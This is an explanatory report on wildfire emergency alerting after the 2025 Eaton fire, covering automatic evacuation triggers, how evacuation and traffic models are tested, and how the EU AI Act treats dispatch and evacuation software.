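On 9 January, two days after the Eaton fire started, an evacuation warning intended for a small group of residents near Calabasas went to nearly every phone in Los Angeles County. Nearly 10 million people received it, some of them several times, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*.

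Officials later blamed the false alerts on a glitch in the Genasys software, possibly caused by a network disruption. According to FOX LA's *False wildfire alerts in LA blamed on software failure*, a congressional report also attributed them to a software failure that has since been corrected, and called for more funding and oversight of alert systems.

If this explanation is right, staff approved a warning for a small area and the error arose between their screen and the phone networks, where they could not see it, so human approval did not fail. A check comparing the area the operator had selected with the area about to receive the message was either missing or did not work. A computer can make that comparison instantly, and could hold any message addressed to a whole county until someone confirmed it.

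On 7 January, the first day of the fires, a county official had reported a related problem to Genasys. The map showed two zones selected, but the monitoring system showed only one alert, according to emails described in ABC News' *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion*. This may have been a different fault, but it was already a reason to doubt that the message sent always matched the map on the screen.

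Elected leaders and emergency managers acknowledged that the mistaken alert made later ones less credible. KNX News reports that McChrystal's review of alerts during those fires did not mention the mistaken alert.

The delay in west Altadena had a different cause. The chief executive of Genasys told shareholders in March 2025 that the delay was not a technical error, and according to the later reviews, it occurred before anyone entered the zones into the software.

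### What an automatic trigger would have done

An automatic trigger sends an alert when a fire meets a preset condition, such as coming within a given distance of a zone. The argument for using one in Altadena is that it would have removed most of the 67 minutes people took to choose the zones and pass them on. Whether it would have sent the alert in time depends on the condition and the data available to the software.

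Fire-spread models, which use weather, vegetation and slope, are one possible source of data. Citygate argues that a model would not have been effective that night because analysts need regular observations to correct it and no aircraft could provide them. The models also work only in vegetation, not among buildings, so they could not have forecast precisely which streets would burn. A rougher forecast might still have shown that west Altadena was at risk if the fire reached the next canyon, which could be enough to justify a warning. To find out, researchers would have to run a model with only the data that existed that evening.

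The other source is FireGuard, a National Guard programme that uses thermal images from satellites to map the most intense parts of a fire every 15 to 45 minutes. Commanders did not have these maps during the fire, but Citygate used them afterwards to trace the fire's progress. The next table compares several possible triggers with the order at 3:25 a.m. It leaves out the time needed to process and deliver the data.

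| Possible trigger | When it would have gone off | Compared with the actual order |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbouring zone gets an order | 9:00 p.m. | 6 h 25 min earlier |
| Satellite map shows a large westward advance in the mountains | 9:52 p.m. | 5 h 33 min earlier |
| Fire officer reports a burning building in the area | 11:49 p.m. | 3 h 36 min earlier |
| Satellite map shows fire descending into Rubio Canyon, above Altadena | 1:34 a.m. | 1 h 51 min earlier |
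| Satellite map shows the main front west of Lake Avenue | 5:13 a.m. | 1 h 48 min later |

Depending on the rule, an automatic trigger could have warned west Altadena hours sooner or nearly two hours later than the actual alert. The rules near the top look best partly because we know what happened next. Before the fire, nobody had a particular reason to choose Rubio Canyon as the trigger line.

A rule based on distance would be easier to set in advance. The state auditor's findings imply that a half-mile trigger, with perfect information about the fire, would have gone off before the actual alert in all nine groups of zones where people died. But the information would have been imperfect, and a trigger that relied on satellite maps would have missed the first confirmed house fire west of Lake Avenue, which came while those maps still showed the main front in the mountains.

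Much of the benefit of satellite maps would have been available without automatic alerts. If commanders had seen the 1:34 a.m. map immediately and then taken the same 67 minutes to choose zones and send the order, the order would have gone out at 2:41 a.m., 44 minutes earlier than it did. An automatic alert would have saved the other 67 minutes as well. If the map had taken half an hour to arrive, commanders would have sent the order only 14 minutes earlier than they did, while an automatic alert would still have gone out 81 minutes earlier. The case for automation is therefore stronger when the data are slow, because less time is left for human approval.

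Under the rule in the first row, when a zone gets an evacuation order, every zone next to it gets a warning. This requires neither a satellite nor a model. Citygate notes that issuing these warnings was not county policy in January 2025, although commanders sometimes did it. Under the rule, the zones just across Lake Avenue would have received a warning at 9:00 p.m., but those further west would not. Some residents would have ignored a warning, but many had only social media for information. The phrase "The fire is moving east" was spreading there and, according to the county's summary, made some people west of Lake Avenue reluctant to leave.

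### False alarms

Nobody appears to have estimated how many false alarms (alerts to zones that the fire never reaches) these triggers would cause. The Eaton fire alone is not enough to estimate this, because west Altadena burned and almost any early alert there would have been correct.

A rule sensitive enough to trigger an evacuation of west Altadena based on the 9:52 p.m. map might also have triggered one during the 1993 fire in the same mountains. That fire also developed two fronts and destroyed 196 buildings, but firefighters stopped it before it got deep into the communities below. A false cardiac arrest alert in Copenhagen led to at most one unnecessary emergency response. An unnecessary evacuation order puts thousands of people on the road at night and may require moving frail patients, such as the about 250 whom crews took out of a Pasadena convalescent hospital on the evening of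 the Eaton fire. Evacuation traffic models address how well the roads would cope.

Commanders weighed these drawbacks during the fire. Citygate describes considerable discussion between incident command and some of the eastern cities about how many people to displace and when. With a trigger, officials would still make that judgement, but months earlier, when they chose the threshold and had more time to think.

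A warning and an order also have different consequences, so a county could let software warn neighbouring zones by itself while an official still decided who must leave. Alternatively, software could prepare an order and send it unless an official cancelled it within, say, five minutes. That would put a human on the loop, but on the night of the Eaton fire the human would have been someone already handling a new building fire every two minutes, or the one person sending alerts for three fires. The order could easily have gone out without anyone looking at it.

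A person was in charge of the mistaken alert of 9 January too, which weakens it as an argument against automatic triggers. The mistake still means that a county should not let software send alerts unprompted until there is a reliable limit on how many people one message can reach.

Los Angeles County has so far chosen to give commanders better information. According to the Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026), the department has started using FireGuard and is testing OroraTech's satellite tracking, which is supposed to follow embers as well as the main fire when aircraft cannot fly. The department also supports Citygate's proposal for a dedicated information specialist. These changes could shorten the 83 minutes before commanders began choosing zones, but they would do little about the 67 minutes that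 followed unless the county also chooses zones and sends the alert faster.

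## Testing evacuation models and route guidance

Automatic evacuation triggers, which might have warned Altadena sooner, need a threshold for how close a fire can come before people have to leave. Evacuation models can estimate this threshold and predict where traffic will jam, and some also recommend routes. Researchers have compared such models with drills and with records of past fires, but apparently no one has published a trial of one in a live evacuation.

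### From fire spread to clearance time

WUI-NITY is a free evacuation model built by an international group of researchers. It is named partly after the wildland-urban interface (WUI), where houses meet wild vegetation. *The simulation of wildland-urban interface fire evacuation* introduced the model and describes its linked simulations of fire, pedestrians and traffic.

The fire simulation estimates when flames will reach each place. The second simulation uses a response curve, the share of households that have left by each minute after the alert. The traffic simulation places their cars on a road map and sends them to safety by the shortest route, the fastest route or one the planner has chosen. The spreading fire can make some destinations unavailable (Gwynne, 2022, *WUI-NITY 3*). The clearance time runs until the last car arrives. A planner can look for better routes by changing them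 and rerunning the model, or an algorithm can search for the best combination.

Cars slow down as a road fills. One of the formulas WUI-NITY uses for this is the Greenshields model:

Speed = speed on an empty road × (1 − density / jam density)

The number of cars that get through each hour is their speed times their density, the number of cars per kilometre. In this model, it peaks at half the jam density (the density at which traffic stops) and falls as the road gets more crowded. Telling everyone to leave at once can therefore empty a town more slowly than evacuating one zone at a time.

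A simpler calculation shows how clearance time determines a trigger. Suppose a town has 3,000 cars and two lanes out, each carrying 600 cars an hour. Every household needs 30 minutes to prepare, and a fire is approaching at 2 km/h.

Clearance time = 0.5 + 3,000 / (2 × 600) = 3 hours

Trigger distance = 3 hours × 2 km/h = 6 km

The evacuation must begin while the fire is at least 6 km away. If a crash closes one lane, the clearance time rises to 5.5 hours and the trigger distance to 11 km.

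| Change to the example | Clearance time | Trigger distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 hours | 6 km |
| One lane closes | 5.5 hours | 11 km |
| Each lane carries 14.2% fewer cars | 3.4 hours | 6.8 km |
| Households need 90 minutes to prepare | 4 hours | 8 km |
| The fire moves at 4 km/h | 3 hours | 12 km |

The third row uses researchers' estimate of the capacity lost on Interstate 5 during California's 2020 Silverado fire. *A Graph Learning Approach for Network-Wide Real-Time Traffic Flow Prediction* (Rafi and Hasan, 2026) cites this estimate, along with a capacity loss of about 5% in the 2019 Kincade fire.

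Some fires start too close for any trigger to work. If the fire in the example starts 4 km away, the town has two hours. Preparation takes half an hour, so 1,800 cars can get out in the remaining 90 minutes and 1,200 are still in town when the fire arrives.

WUI-NITY's developers have also built a tool, k-PERIL, that draws a trigger line around a community by comparing the time people need to get out with the time the fire would take to arrive. *WUI-NITY 4* (Ronchi, Wahlqvist and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that allows for uncertainty in both times. A planner could then choose a line that leaves enough time in, say, 95 of 100 simulated fires.

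### Why live trials are difficult

Few towns evacuate often enough to test a model, and each fire differs in its wind, warning time and blocked roads. But Canada as a whole averaged 30 wildfire evacuations a year between 1980 and 2021, according to *Drilling for disaster preparedness* (Dugstad, Bénichou and colleagues, 2026). Agencies that pooled their records could test a model much sooner than any one town could.

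Evacuation routes are harder to randomise than individual emergency calls. In Copenhagen, researchers could randomise calls because an alert in one call had little effect on the next. Drivers on one evacuation route would leave more room on the other, so the two groups would affect each other's results even if both routes looked equally good. To avoid this, a trial of route guidance would have to randomise whole evacuations. Officials also could not ethically send half a street down a road they expected to jam.

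Advice based on a traffic forecast also changes the traffic. If a model predicts a four-hour jam on the main road, officials may send half the cars another way. The main road may then clear in two hours, which will make the forecast look wrong even though it was useful.

Guo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions*, tested a rule that recommends whichever route looks fastest at the moment. In a small simulation with two starting points, the rule sent everyone down the shorter routes, which met at a bottleneck. Total travel time was 444 hours, compared with 122 for the best possible plan.

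Guo and colleagues point out that drivers who get bad directions may ignore the next ones. They also note that compliance can't be measured when drivers are advised to take the usual road, because they would have gone that way anyway.

### Checking the software and reconstructing fires

The easiest test is verification, which checks whether the software calculates correctly. For example, a tester might simulate a known number of cars on a road of known capacity and compare the simulated travel time with the correct answer. Gwynne reports that no standard set of such tests existed for wildfire evacuation models, so the WUI-NITY team wrote one. The simulated results differed from the correct answers by 0.5% to 8%. The team built the tests into the software to repeat them after each update. A model that passes all of these tests can still be wrong about how soon people leave home.

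Reconstructing a real fire tests some of those assumptions. The WUI-NITY team used highway data from the Kincade fire, in which about 186,000 people evacuated, and found that the model's theoretical speeds were comparable to measured ones. This supports the formula linking speed to density on that kind of road, but it doesn't test the model's clearance time for a town.

Researchers can also use a reconstruction to explore what might have happened. *Macroscopic Traffic Flow Network Modeling For Wildfire Evacuation* (2026) simulated the 2023 fire in Lahaina, Hawaii, and found that controlling road junctions differently let more cars get out. This result can't be checked directly because the fire can't be repeated.

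Phone location data record when people left. Jiang, Lovreglio and colleagues (2026) studied the Palisades and Eaton fires in *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data*. According to Rafi and Hasan, about 40% of the evacuations observed in that study took place on the first day. Phone data can also reveal people a model has left out. Dugstad and colleagues cite a study of a 2023 Canadian fire in which many people left neighbourhoods not under an evacuation order. A model that counts cars only in the ordered zones would underestimate the traffic. But location data are sparse in remote areas and do not show what people did between the alert and their departure.

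Surveys can fill some of that gap. *From Perceptions to Decisions* (2025) used survey answers from one fire to train a model of who evacuates, then tested it on another fire in a different state. The model predicted evacuation decisions better than existing methods. This is a harder test than predicting held-back answers from the same fire, although it still relies on what survivors remember.

### The Roxborough Park drills

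Roxborough Park, a community of about 1,000 homes among wooded hills in Colorado, held an evacuation drill in July 2019. The drill had 133 registered households, and perhaps ten more turned up. Observers at the exits recorded delays of 2 to 105 minutes after the alert, with an average of 23.

The researchers then simulated the drill in nine ways, combining three sets of departure times with three ways of choosing routes. WUI-NITY's estimates of how long 99% of cars took to arrive were off by 1% to 20%. The best run, which used the routes people had actually taken and the departure times observed at the exits, was within 1%. The model did worse on the last car, which had arrived 48 minutes after all the others, and its clearance times were 27% to 40% too short.

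The 1% error is weak evidence of how well WUI-NITY would forecast a future evacuation, because the researchers knew the outcome and gave the model the drill's actual departure times and routes. In a real fire, a planner would have to guess both.

Choosing the right inputs was also difficult. WUI-NITY did best with departure times observed at the exits, while a second model, EMS, did best with the times residents reported leaving home, because it simulates the journey from the house to the exit separately. Giving EMS the exit times counted that journey twice, and in one run its 99% estimate was wrong by 78%. A planner without drill results for comparison might not notice the error.

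The drill also barely tested the traffic simulation. With so few cars, the roads never filled, and the results depended almost entirely on when people left.

The community held another drill in June 2024. This time residents knew the date but not the hour, and the organisers closed two of the four emergency exits. The order, sent at 9 a.m., described a fire approaching from the south and told people to leave by the northern routes.

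According to Dugstad and colleagues, 90% of cars had set off within 28 minutes and 90% had arrived within 48. These figures cover only the 77 cars that observers recorded both leaving and arriving. Among all 125 cars recorded, 90% had set off within 58 minutes. Some of the missing drivers may have abandoned the drill, and observers may have overlooked others. If the drill is used to set a trigger distance, the extra half-hour of preparation adds a kilometre for a fire moving at 2 km/h.

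Most people followed the recommended routes. Some chose a shorter or more familiar road, and some in the north of the community first drove south, towards the imaginary fire. Nine people said they had received no notification, and some in the south could not understand the telephone message. A model that assumes everyone hears and obeys the order would not account for any of this.

About 12% of households took part, with 177 registered cars. At the same number of cars per household, a full evacuation would involve about 1,460:

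1,057 homes × 177 / 128 ≈ 1,460 cars

The second drill did not test heavy traffic either. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 66, and they knew there was no danger. In a real fire, people might leave sooner because they can see smoke, or later because they are looking for a child or a pet.

Drills have a direct benefit as well. Participants' average rating of their own preparedness rose from 2.8 to 3.7 out of 5.

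### Virtual reality and exercises

Researchers can use virtual reality to measure behaviour that would be too dangerous to study on a real road. In 2022, Gwynne knew of only one study of how individuals drive in smoke, and it used virtual reality. The WUI-NITY team used that study's results to make simulated cars slow down as smoke thickens, and Ronchi and colleagues have since run further experiments in Canada and Sweden. Such experiments can improve one input to a model but cannot validate its clearance time. People wearing a headset also know they are safe, and participants in the robot guide experiment may have guessed that they were too.

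Crosby, Johns and colleagues (2025), in *Utilizing Virtual Reality for Wildfire Evacuation Training*, built a virtual reality training game in which players have ten minutes to pack before a fire arrives. Nine of the ten people in a pilot test said it felt like a real evacuation, but four felt at least somewhat sick. The researchers have not yet tested whether players prepare better at home, and the game does not cover routes.

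Exercises in emergency centres could test how officials respond to a model. An organiser could give them a clearance time that is an hour too short and see whether anyone questions it. Recent exercises have had other aims. Betzsold, Otte and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research*, describe three held in Nashua, Boulder and Seattle, in which emergency managers and others proposed 13 technologies they would like to have. None of the three measured the accuracy of a model.

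### Machine learning forecasts

Rafi and Hasan built a model that forecasts how many vehicles will pass each of 1,820 highway detectors in the Los Angeles region over the next six hours. They trained it on traffic from October to December 2024, then tested it on records from 7 and 8 January 2025, when the Palisades and Eaton fires were burning. The model received no information about fires, closures or evacuation orders.

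| Roads | Average error one hour ahead | Average error six hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 6.4% | 12.4% |
| Interstate 405, near the Palisades fire | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Highway 101, near the Palisades fire | 5.8% | 14.0% |
| Interstate 210, near the Eaton fire | 12.1% | 25.4% |

When predicting traffic one hour ahead, the model accounted for 98% of the variation across the network (R² = 0.98). A high figure is easier to reach here because much of that variation is the ordinary difference between busy and quiet roads and between day and night, and many of the detectors were far from either fire. Rafi and Hasan's model beat the six other trained models they tested, but they did not compare it with a simple rule, such as repeating the traffic from the same hour a week earlier. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the evacuation's effect on traffic the model predicted.

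The errors on Interstate 210 are more relevant to evacuees, although they look larger partly because the road carried less traffic. A correct forecast could still mislead an official, because few vehicles pass a detector whether the road is nearly empty or jammed. The detectors were on highways, so the results don't cover the residential streets that people must use first.

### A learned router

Guo and colleagues trained software to recommend routes using reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. They worked entirely in simulation, with four groups of drivers crossing part of the highway network of eastern Massachusetts. Each group had three possible routes. The software revised its advice every 15 minutes for three hours and had to learn from drivers' choices how likely they were to follow it.

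The researchers scored each method by total travel time plus penalties for people who had not reached safety after three hours:

| Guidance | Average cost in hours |
|---|---|
| None, so everyone takes the usual route | 27,020 |
| Drivers split equally among the three routes | 7,981 |
| One calculated plan, never updated | 3,542 |
| Best of the simpler rules, updated every 15 minutes | 3,505 |
| Learned router | 3,318 |

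The learned router scored 87.7% lower on the cost measure than no guidance, and 5.3% lower than the best simpler rule, even though that rule had perfect information about drivers' willingness to comply. After three hours, an average of 203 people were still on the road with the learned router, compared with about 230 with the simpler rule.

Most of the benefit did not require machine learning. The plan that was never updated achieved nearly all of the saving:

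(27,020 − 3,542) / (27,020 − 3,318) ≈ 99%

A town could prepare such a plan on paper, provided it had good estimates of traffic and compliance.

The scenario also favoured guidance. All four usual routes shared one road, where an incident could cut capacity by 80%, and each group had a bypass less than 1% longer. The simulated drivers always accepted their assigned destination, and the researchers' formula determined whether they took the recommended route. The 87.7% figure therefore applies to this scenario, and real drivers might respond quite differently.

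*Wildfire Emergency Response and Evacuation Framework Using Drones* (Kulhandjian, 2025) reports that prototype testing produced 28% faster evacuations. This result needs even more caution because the paper also describes its results as preliminary simulations and leaves real-world testing to later phases.

### Scoring forecasts from live fires

A silent trial during real fires would be a better test of a forecasting model, because hidden forecasts cannot change the traffic. Researchers would save each forecast with the time, the model version and the data available at that time. Before the first fire, they would choose what to measure, such as hourly traffic on particular roads and the time by which 90% of residents had left.

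The trial would need to include fires in which the model predicted a jam that never happened. Researchers could not estimate the model's false alarm rate from famous disasters alone.

Rafi and Hasan's test comes fairly close to this, since they trained the model only on earlier data. But they ran the test afterwards, on records they had cleaned by removing faulty detectors and filling gaps. Software used during a fire would have to cope with detectors failing while it ran.

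### How planners use the models

Planners mostly use evacuation models before a fire. In Nevada County, California, emergency managers use software from Ladris, a local company, to simulate evacuations and decide where to clear vegetation or improve roads. Residents can also run simulations with a public tool, which YubaNet says is "not designed to be used in an emergency". In *Redrawing the wildfire evacuation map*, the company GHD suggests using WUI-NITY, a model it helped develop, to find out what would happen if a bridge closed or a new neighbourhood was built.

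Firehouse's *Central Texas Fire Departments Adopt Wildfire Technology* describes four departments adopting two products. One, FiSci, simulates fires, so a department can compare a 100-foot strip of thinned vegetation with a 200-foot one before paying for either. Ken Bailey, one of the chiefs, calls FiSci "a sundial, not a watch". The other product comes from Genasys, whose software Los Angeles County used to send its alerts. In less than five minutes, the product estimates how many people and vehicles are in an area and helps staff choose routes and shelters.

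A model can have a fair amount of error and still compare options correctly. If it makes every clearance time 20% too short, it will still correctly show that a second bridge would help more than a wider road. Error matters more when the clearance time is used to set the trigger for starting an evacuation. If the true clearance time is 3 hours, an estimate that is 20% too short will start the evacuation 36 minutes too late.

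Neither article about these products reports a test of their accuracy. An independent test of the evacuation estimates from Ladris or Genasys, if one has been published, is hard to find. The companies' descriptions show what they claim to offer but are not evidence of how well it works. A county could ask a vendor to simulate a past local evacuation without seeing the traffic counts, and then compare the simulation with those counts.

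The U.S. Fire Administration's *National Wildfire Evacuation Planning Guidance* gives local agencies a template for an evacuation plan. The template covers hazard assessment, evacuation zones and the decision points for evacuating them. It also covers routes, traffic control, public messages, help for people who cannot leave by themselves and residents' return. Clearance times are most useful for setting the decision points.

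The guidance recommends separate strategies for fires that allow a phased evacuation and fires that give almost no warning. For the second kind, it recommends planning temporary refuge areas where people can shelter if roads are blocked or time runs out. The 1,200 cars left behind in the earlier example show why a town might need them. The guidance also encourages drills and reviews after each event, but it is advisory, so agencies can adapt or ignore it.

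### Navigation apps

Many drivers get their directions from an app that no emergency manager has checked. In December 2017, as fires burned in Los Angeles, police told drivers not to rely on apps such as Google Maps and Waze near the flames, according to KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017). Officers at roadblocks had to turn back cars that apps had sent there, according to a report in the AI Incident Database (2017).

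When Waze detects gridlock, it normally sends drivers down quieter streets, as USA Today's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017) explains. During the California fires, some streets were quiet because officials had evacuated them. Los Angeles Daily News' *Waze, Google Maps make traffic matters worse during Skirball and Creek fires* (2017) describes a city council motion that blamed the apps for causing congestion where officials were trying to close streets. Many of the drivers were apparently commuters passing through, but they could still get in the way of people leaving.

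Waze worked with the city's transport department to mark dangerous roads as closed. Mashable (2017) reported about 110 closed segments, and Carrier Management (2017) reported about 150. Waze also began showing evacuation routes and shelters, but it struggled to keep up with the fires. Information about each closure had to pass from the street to an official, then to Waze, and then to drivers' phones.

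In 2020, Google added wildfire boundaries to Google Maps, along with warnings for drivers approaching a fire. This helps when the boundary is up to date, but in a fire like the Eaton fire, houses can burn well ahead of the mapped front. Agencies could also send apps whole evacuation zones instead of individual road closures. The apps would then have to keep through traffic out of a zone while still giving directions to residents leaving it.

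Not everyone would follow directions from better apps. Washington State University's page *Researchers work to improve wildfire evacuation planning* describes a survey with more than 700 responses from California, Oregon and Colorado, in which many people said they would follow familiar routes instead of GPS directions. Visitors and commuters probably depend on apps more.

Navigation companies have more chances to test their guidance than developers of evacuation models do, because roads close every day for crashes, floods and building work. Without waiting for a fire, a company could measure how long its app keeps sending drivers towards a road after officials have closed it.

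## What European and American rules require

Developers and dispatch centres can choose to run most of the tests described so far, but whether the law requires them to depends on what the software is for and where they use it. From 2 December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will set detailed requirements for software that assesses emergency calls or ranks patients, but it probably doesn't cover most evacuation software. In the United States, federal agencies have comparable duties for their own AI, while the cities and counties that run most 911 centres have very few. Neither the EU nor the US clearly requires a prospective trial, or evidence that human overseers catch the software's mistakes.

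### Which dispatch software is high-risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and applies most of its requirements to uses it classes as high-risk, many of which are listed in Annex III. Point 5(d) of the annex covers AI intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, to set priorities among dispatches, or to triage emergency patients.

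The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give examples:

| Software | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rates the urgency of calls to 112, the European emergency number, and routes responders | High-risk | Classifies calls and sets priorities |
| Listens to a live call for signs of a life-threatening emergency and assists the call-taker | High-risk | Helps to classify the call |
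| Flags queued calls that seem life-threatening | High-risk | Classifies calls, although a person decides what to do |
| Recommends where to send crews during a wildfire | High-risk | Helps decide when and where to dispatch |
| Transcribes unclear calls and picks out keywords | Outside point 5(d) | Does not evaluate or classify the call |
| Models how a wildfire might spread | Outside point 5(d) | Has no link to dispatch |
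| Interprets weather data so that commanders can position crews in advance | Covered but exempt | Only prepares a decision that people evaluate and confirm |
| Shows a commander where casualties are and their body temperature | Covered but exempt | Presents facts without ranking patients |

The second example closely resembles Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts. The Swedish ranking tool would also be high-risk, and so would Seattle's prompts if a European city used them. A dispatcher's power to overrule the software does not change this, because the European Commission considers that human involvement "has no effect on the classification".

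The draft treats transcription differently from evaluation, but a call-taker might react to the words "not breathing" highlighted in a transcript much as she would to an alert. A vendor could be tempted to describe an alert as a transcription feature. Two principles in the draft limit this. Regulators would assess linked components as one system if together they influence a decision, and they would consider a product's marketing as well as its terms and conditions, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains.

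A provider can also claim an exemption for a system that performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for a human assessment, improves work a person has already finished, or looks for patterns in past decisions. The New Orleans crash filter would be a hard case. It looks for duplicate calls, and the Act's introductory text lists detecting duplicate applications as an example of a narrow procedural task. But if the filter mistakes a second crash for a duplicate, the report may be lost for good, whereas an office can reopen an application it wrongly set aside. A tool that scores individual patients would have a weaker claim because the exemption excludes systems that profile people, and profiling includes automatically assessing someone's health from personal data.

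The Act also applies only to systems that infer how to produce their output, not to those that simply carry out rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered the software that failed in London in 1992.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. Consultation on the draft ended on 23 July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. It does not appear to have done so by early December.

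### Duties of developers and dispatch centres

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. For dispatch software, the provider is usually a company and the deployer an ambulance service or emergency call centre.

Article 9 requires the provider to identify risks, reduce them and test the system before release. The tests must use measures and thresholds that the provider set beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. A company might decide, for example, that its software must put the sicker of two patients first at least 70% of the time. The Act doesn't set such a figure. Another provision requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so a buyer will at least know which measure the company chose and how the system scored.

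Article 14 deals with oversight. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in such a way that its overseers can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
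- stop the system safely

A dispatch centre can safely use a stop button only if its staff can keep working without the software. When the London Ambulance Service's dispatch system crashed on 4 November 1992, there was little disruption because staff could switch to paper, telephone and radio. A provider can design software that halts cleanly, but only the centre can make sure its staff are prepared for that.

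Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer, here the dispatch centre, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A centre could therefore be in breach if its dispatchers had the formal right to overrule the software but no time to question it. The centre must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to create a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the logs record each recommendation and the dispatcher's final choice, the centre can calculate how often dispatchers follow the recommendations.

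The same article requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. A European city would have to tell emergency callers about the prompts, which Seattle does not do. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. A patient who waited hours after being ranked low could use this right to find out whether software had contributed to the delay. The Act doesn't specify how a call centre should inform a caller during an emergency.

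Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most of the systems listed in Annex III. For a dispatch tool, the assessment would describe how the centre will use it, whom it could harm, who will oversee it and what people can do if something goes wrong. A centre might write that the tool could rank callers with strong accents too low, and that a nurse will review those calls.

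Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after release, throughout its life. The Swedish researchers did something similar when they tracked how closely risk scores matched patients' vital signs. Providers must also report serious incidents, including deaths, to the authorities. But providers can only report incidents they learn about, and a dispatch centre often doesn't find out what happened to a patient after the ambulance left.

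*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, relaxed some of these duties. When deployers assess effects on fundamental rights, they can now refer to their data protection assessment instead of repeating parts of it, and the Commission's AI Office will provide a questionnaire to simplify the process. The Commission will publish guidance on monitoring, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to dispatch software. The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. High-risk systems must still have competent overseers under a separate requirement.

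### Does the Act require proof that oversight works?

Read strictly, the Act would require providers to test the dispatcher and the software together. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, and tests under Article 9 must ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements, including that one. A company would struggle to know that oversight is effective if it has never measured how many wrong recommendations dispatchers correct.

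The text also supports a more lenient reading. Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do but sets no standard for how well they must do it. An override button, a short course and a manual that warns of automation bias could satisfy most of the list. The flight simulator experiments showed that people who have learned about automation bias can still follow many wrong instructions. The assessment under Article 27 must describe the centre's oversight measures but doesn't have to include evidence that they work.

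For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act has no such rule for dispatch, where waiting for a second person could itself do harm.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and that the Act's drafting history does not explain why. They argue that the Act misplaces the duty. It requires the provider to make awareness of the bias possible, but the bias also results from workload, training and workplace culture, which the deployer controls. In Copenhagen, for instance, Corti designed the alert, but the ambulance service decided how to introduce it and how dispatchers should respond.

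The dispute may remain theoretical for some time, because providers will mostly judge their own compliance. Dispatch software that falls only under point 5(d) does not need an outside assessor's approval before release. The provider checks it internally, prepares the technical documents and declares that it complies. Regulators can later examine those documents and fine companies that break the rules.

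Harmonised standards could settle the question. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and regulators presume that a system conforming to them meets the corresponding legal requirements. A standard on oversight could, for example, require providers to plant errors in a simulation and report how many the operators catch. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management.

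EU medical device law may require more. If a dispatch tool counts as a medical device, its manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation, gathering and assessing clinical data on the tool's safety and performance. Existing data is sometimes enough, so the manufacturer doesn't always need to run a new trial. Zicari and colleagues advised Copenhagen's ambulance service to find out whether its cardiac arrest software needed approval as a device, and the answer could greatly change the evidence required.

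### Why a live trial could be difficult

Article 9 requires only half of prospective validation. Providers must set thresholds before testing, but real-world testing on events as they happen is optional. A company can therefore rely on past records if they are adequate for its chosen measures.

Article 60 sets the conditions for testing a system in the real world before release. The authorities must approve the provider's test plan, and competent people must oversee the test and be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once, for up to six more.

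The time limit would be short for a dispatch trial. The Copenhagen trial ran for 16 months and the Swedish one for nearly four years, and both were still too small. The two Swedish regions would need about five years to complete a large enough trial, so a provider that wanted a definite answer within the time limit would have to recruit several more regions.

Consent is a bigger obstacle. People who take part in a test under Article 60 must generally give informed consent beforehand, with an exception only for law enforcement. Patients probably count as participants, so a company probably could not enrol them first and tell them afterwards, as the Swedish researchers did. A silent trial should be less risky, but Article 60 contains no explicit exception for it.

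Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces an exemption for systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A university might be able to use this exemption for a silent trial. The exemption fits a trial like the Swedish one less well, because the tool in that trial also helped decide where real ambulances went.

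Article 60 covers tests before release, so its limits don't apply once a product is lawfully on the market. A dispatch centre could then randomise which calls dispatchers handle with the software's output visible, subject to the usual rules on medical research and data protection. A large trial may therefore be easier to run after the software is on the market than before.

### Evacuation software

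Neither Annex III nor the examples in the draft guidelines mention evacuation routing, but the guidelines say that emergency first response services may include organisations providing "search, rescue, and evacuations". Software that decides which nursing home gets the next rescue bus would probably fall under point 5(d), because it sets priorities for sending such a service. Software that directs residents to a road may not, because it does not dispatch anyone, and an estimate of clearance time looks more like the wildfire forecasts that the draft leaves out.

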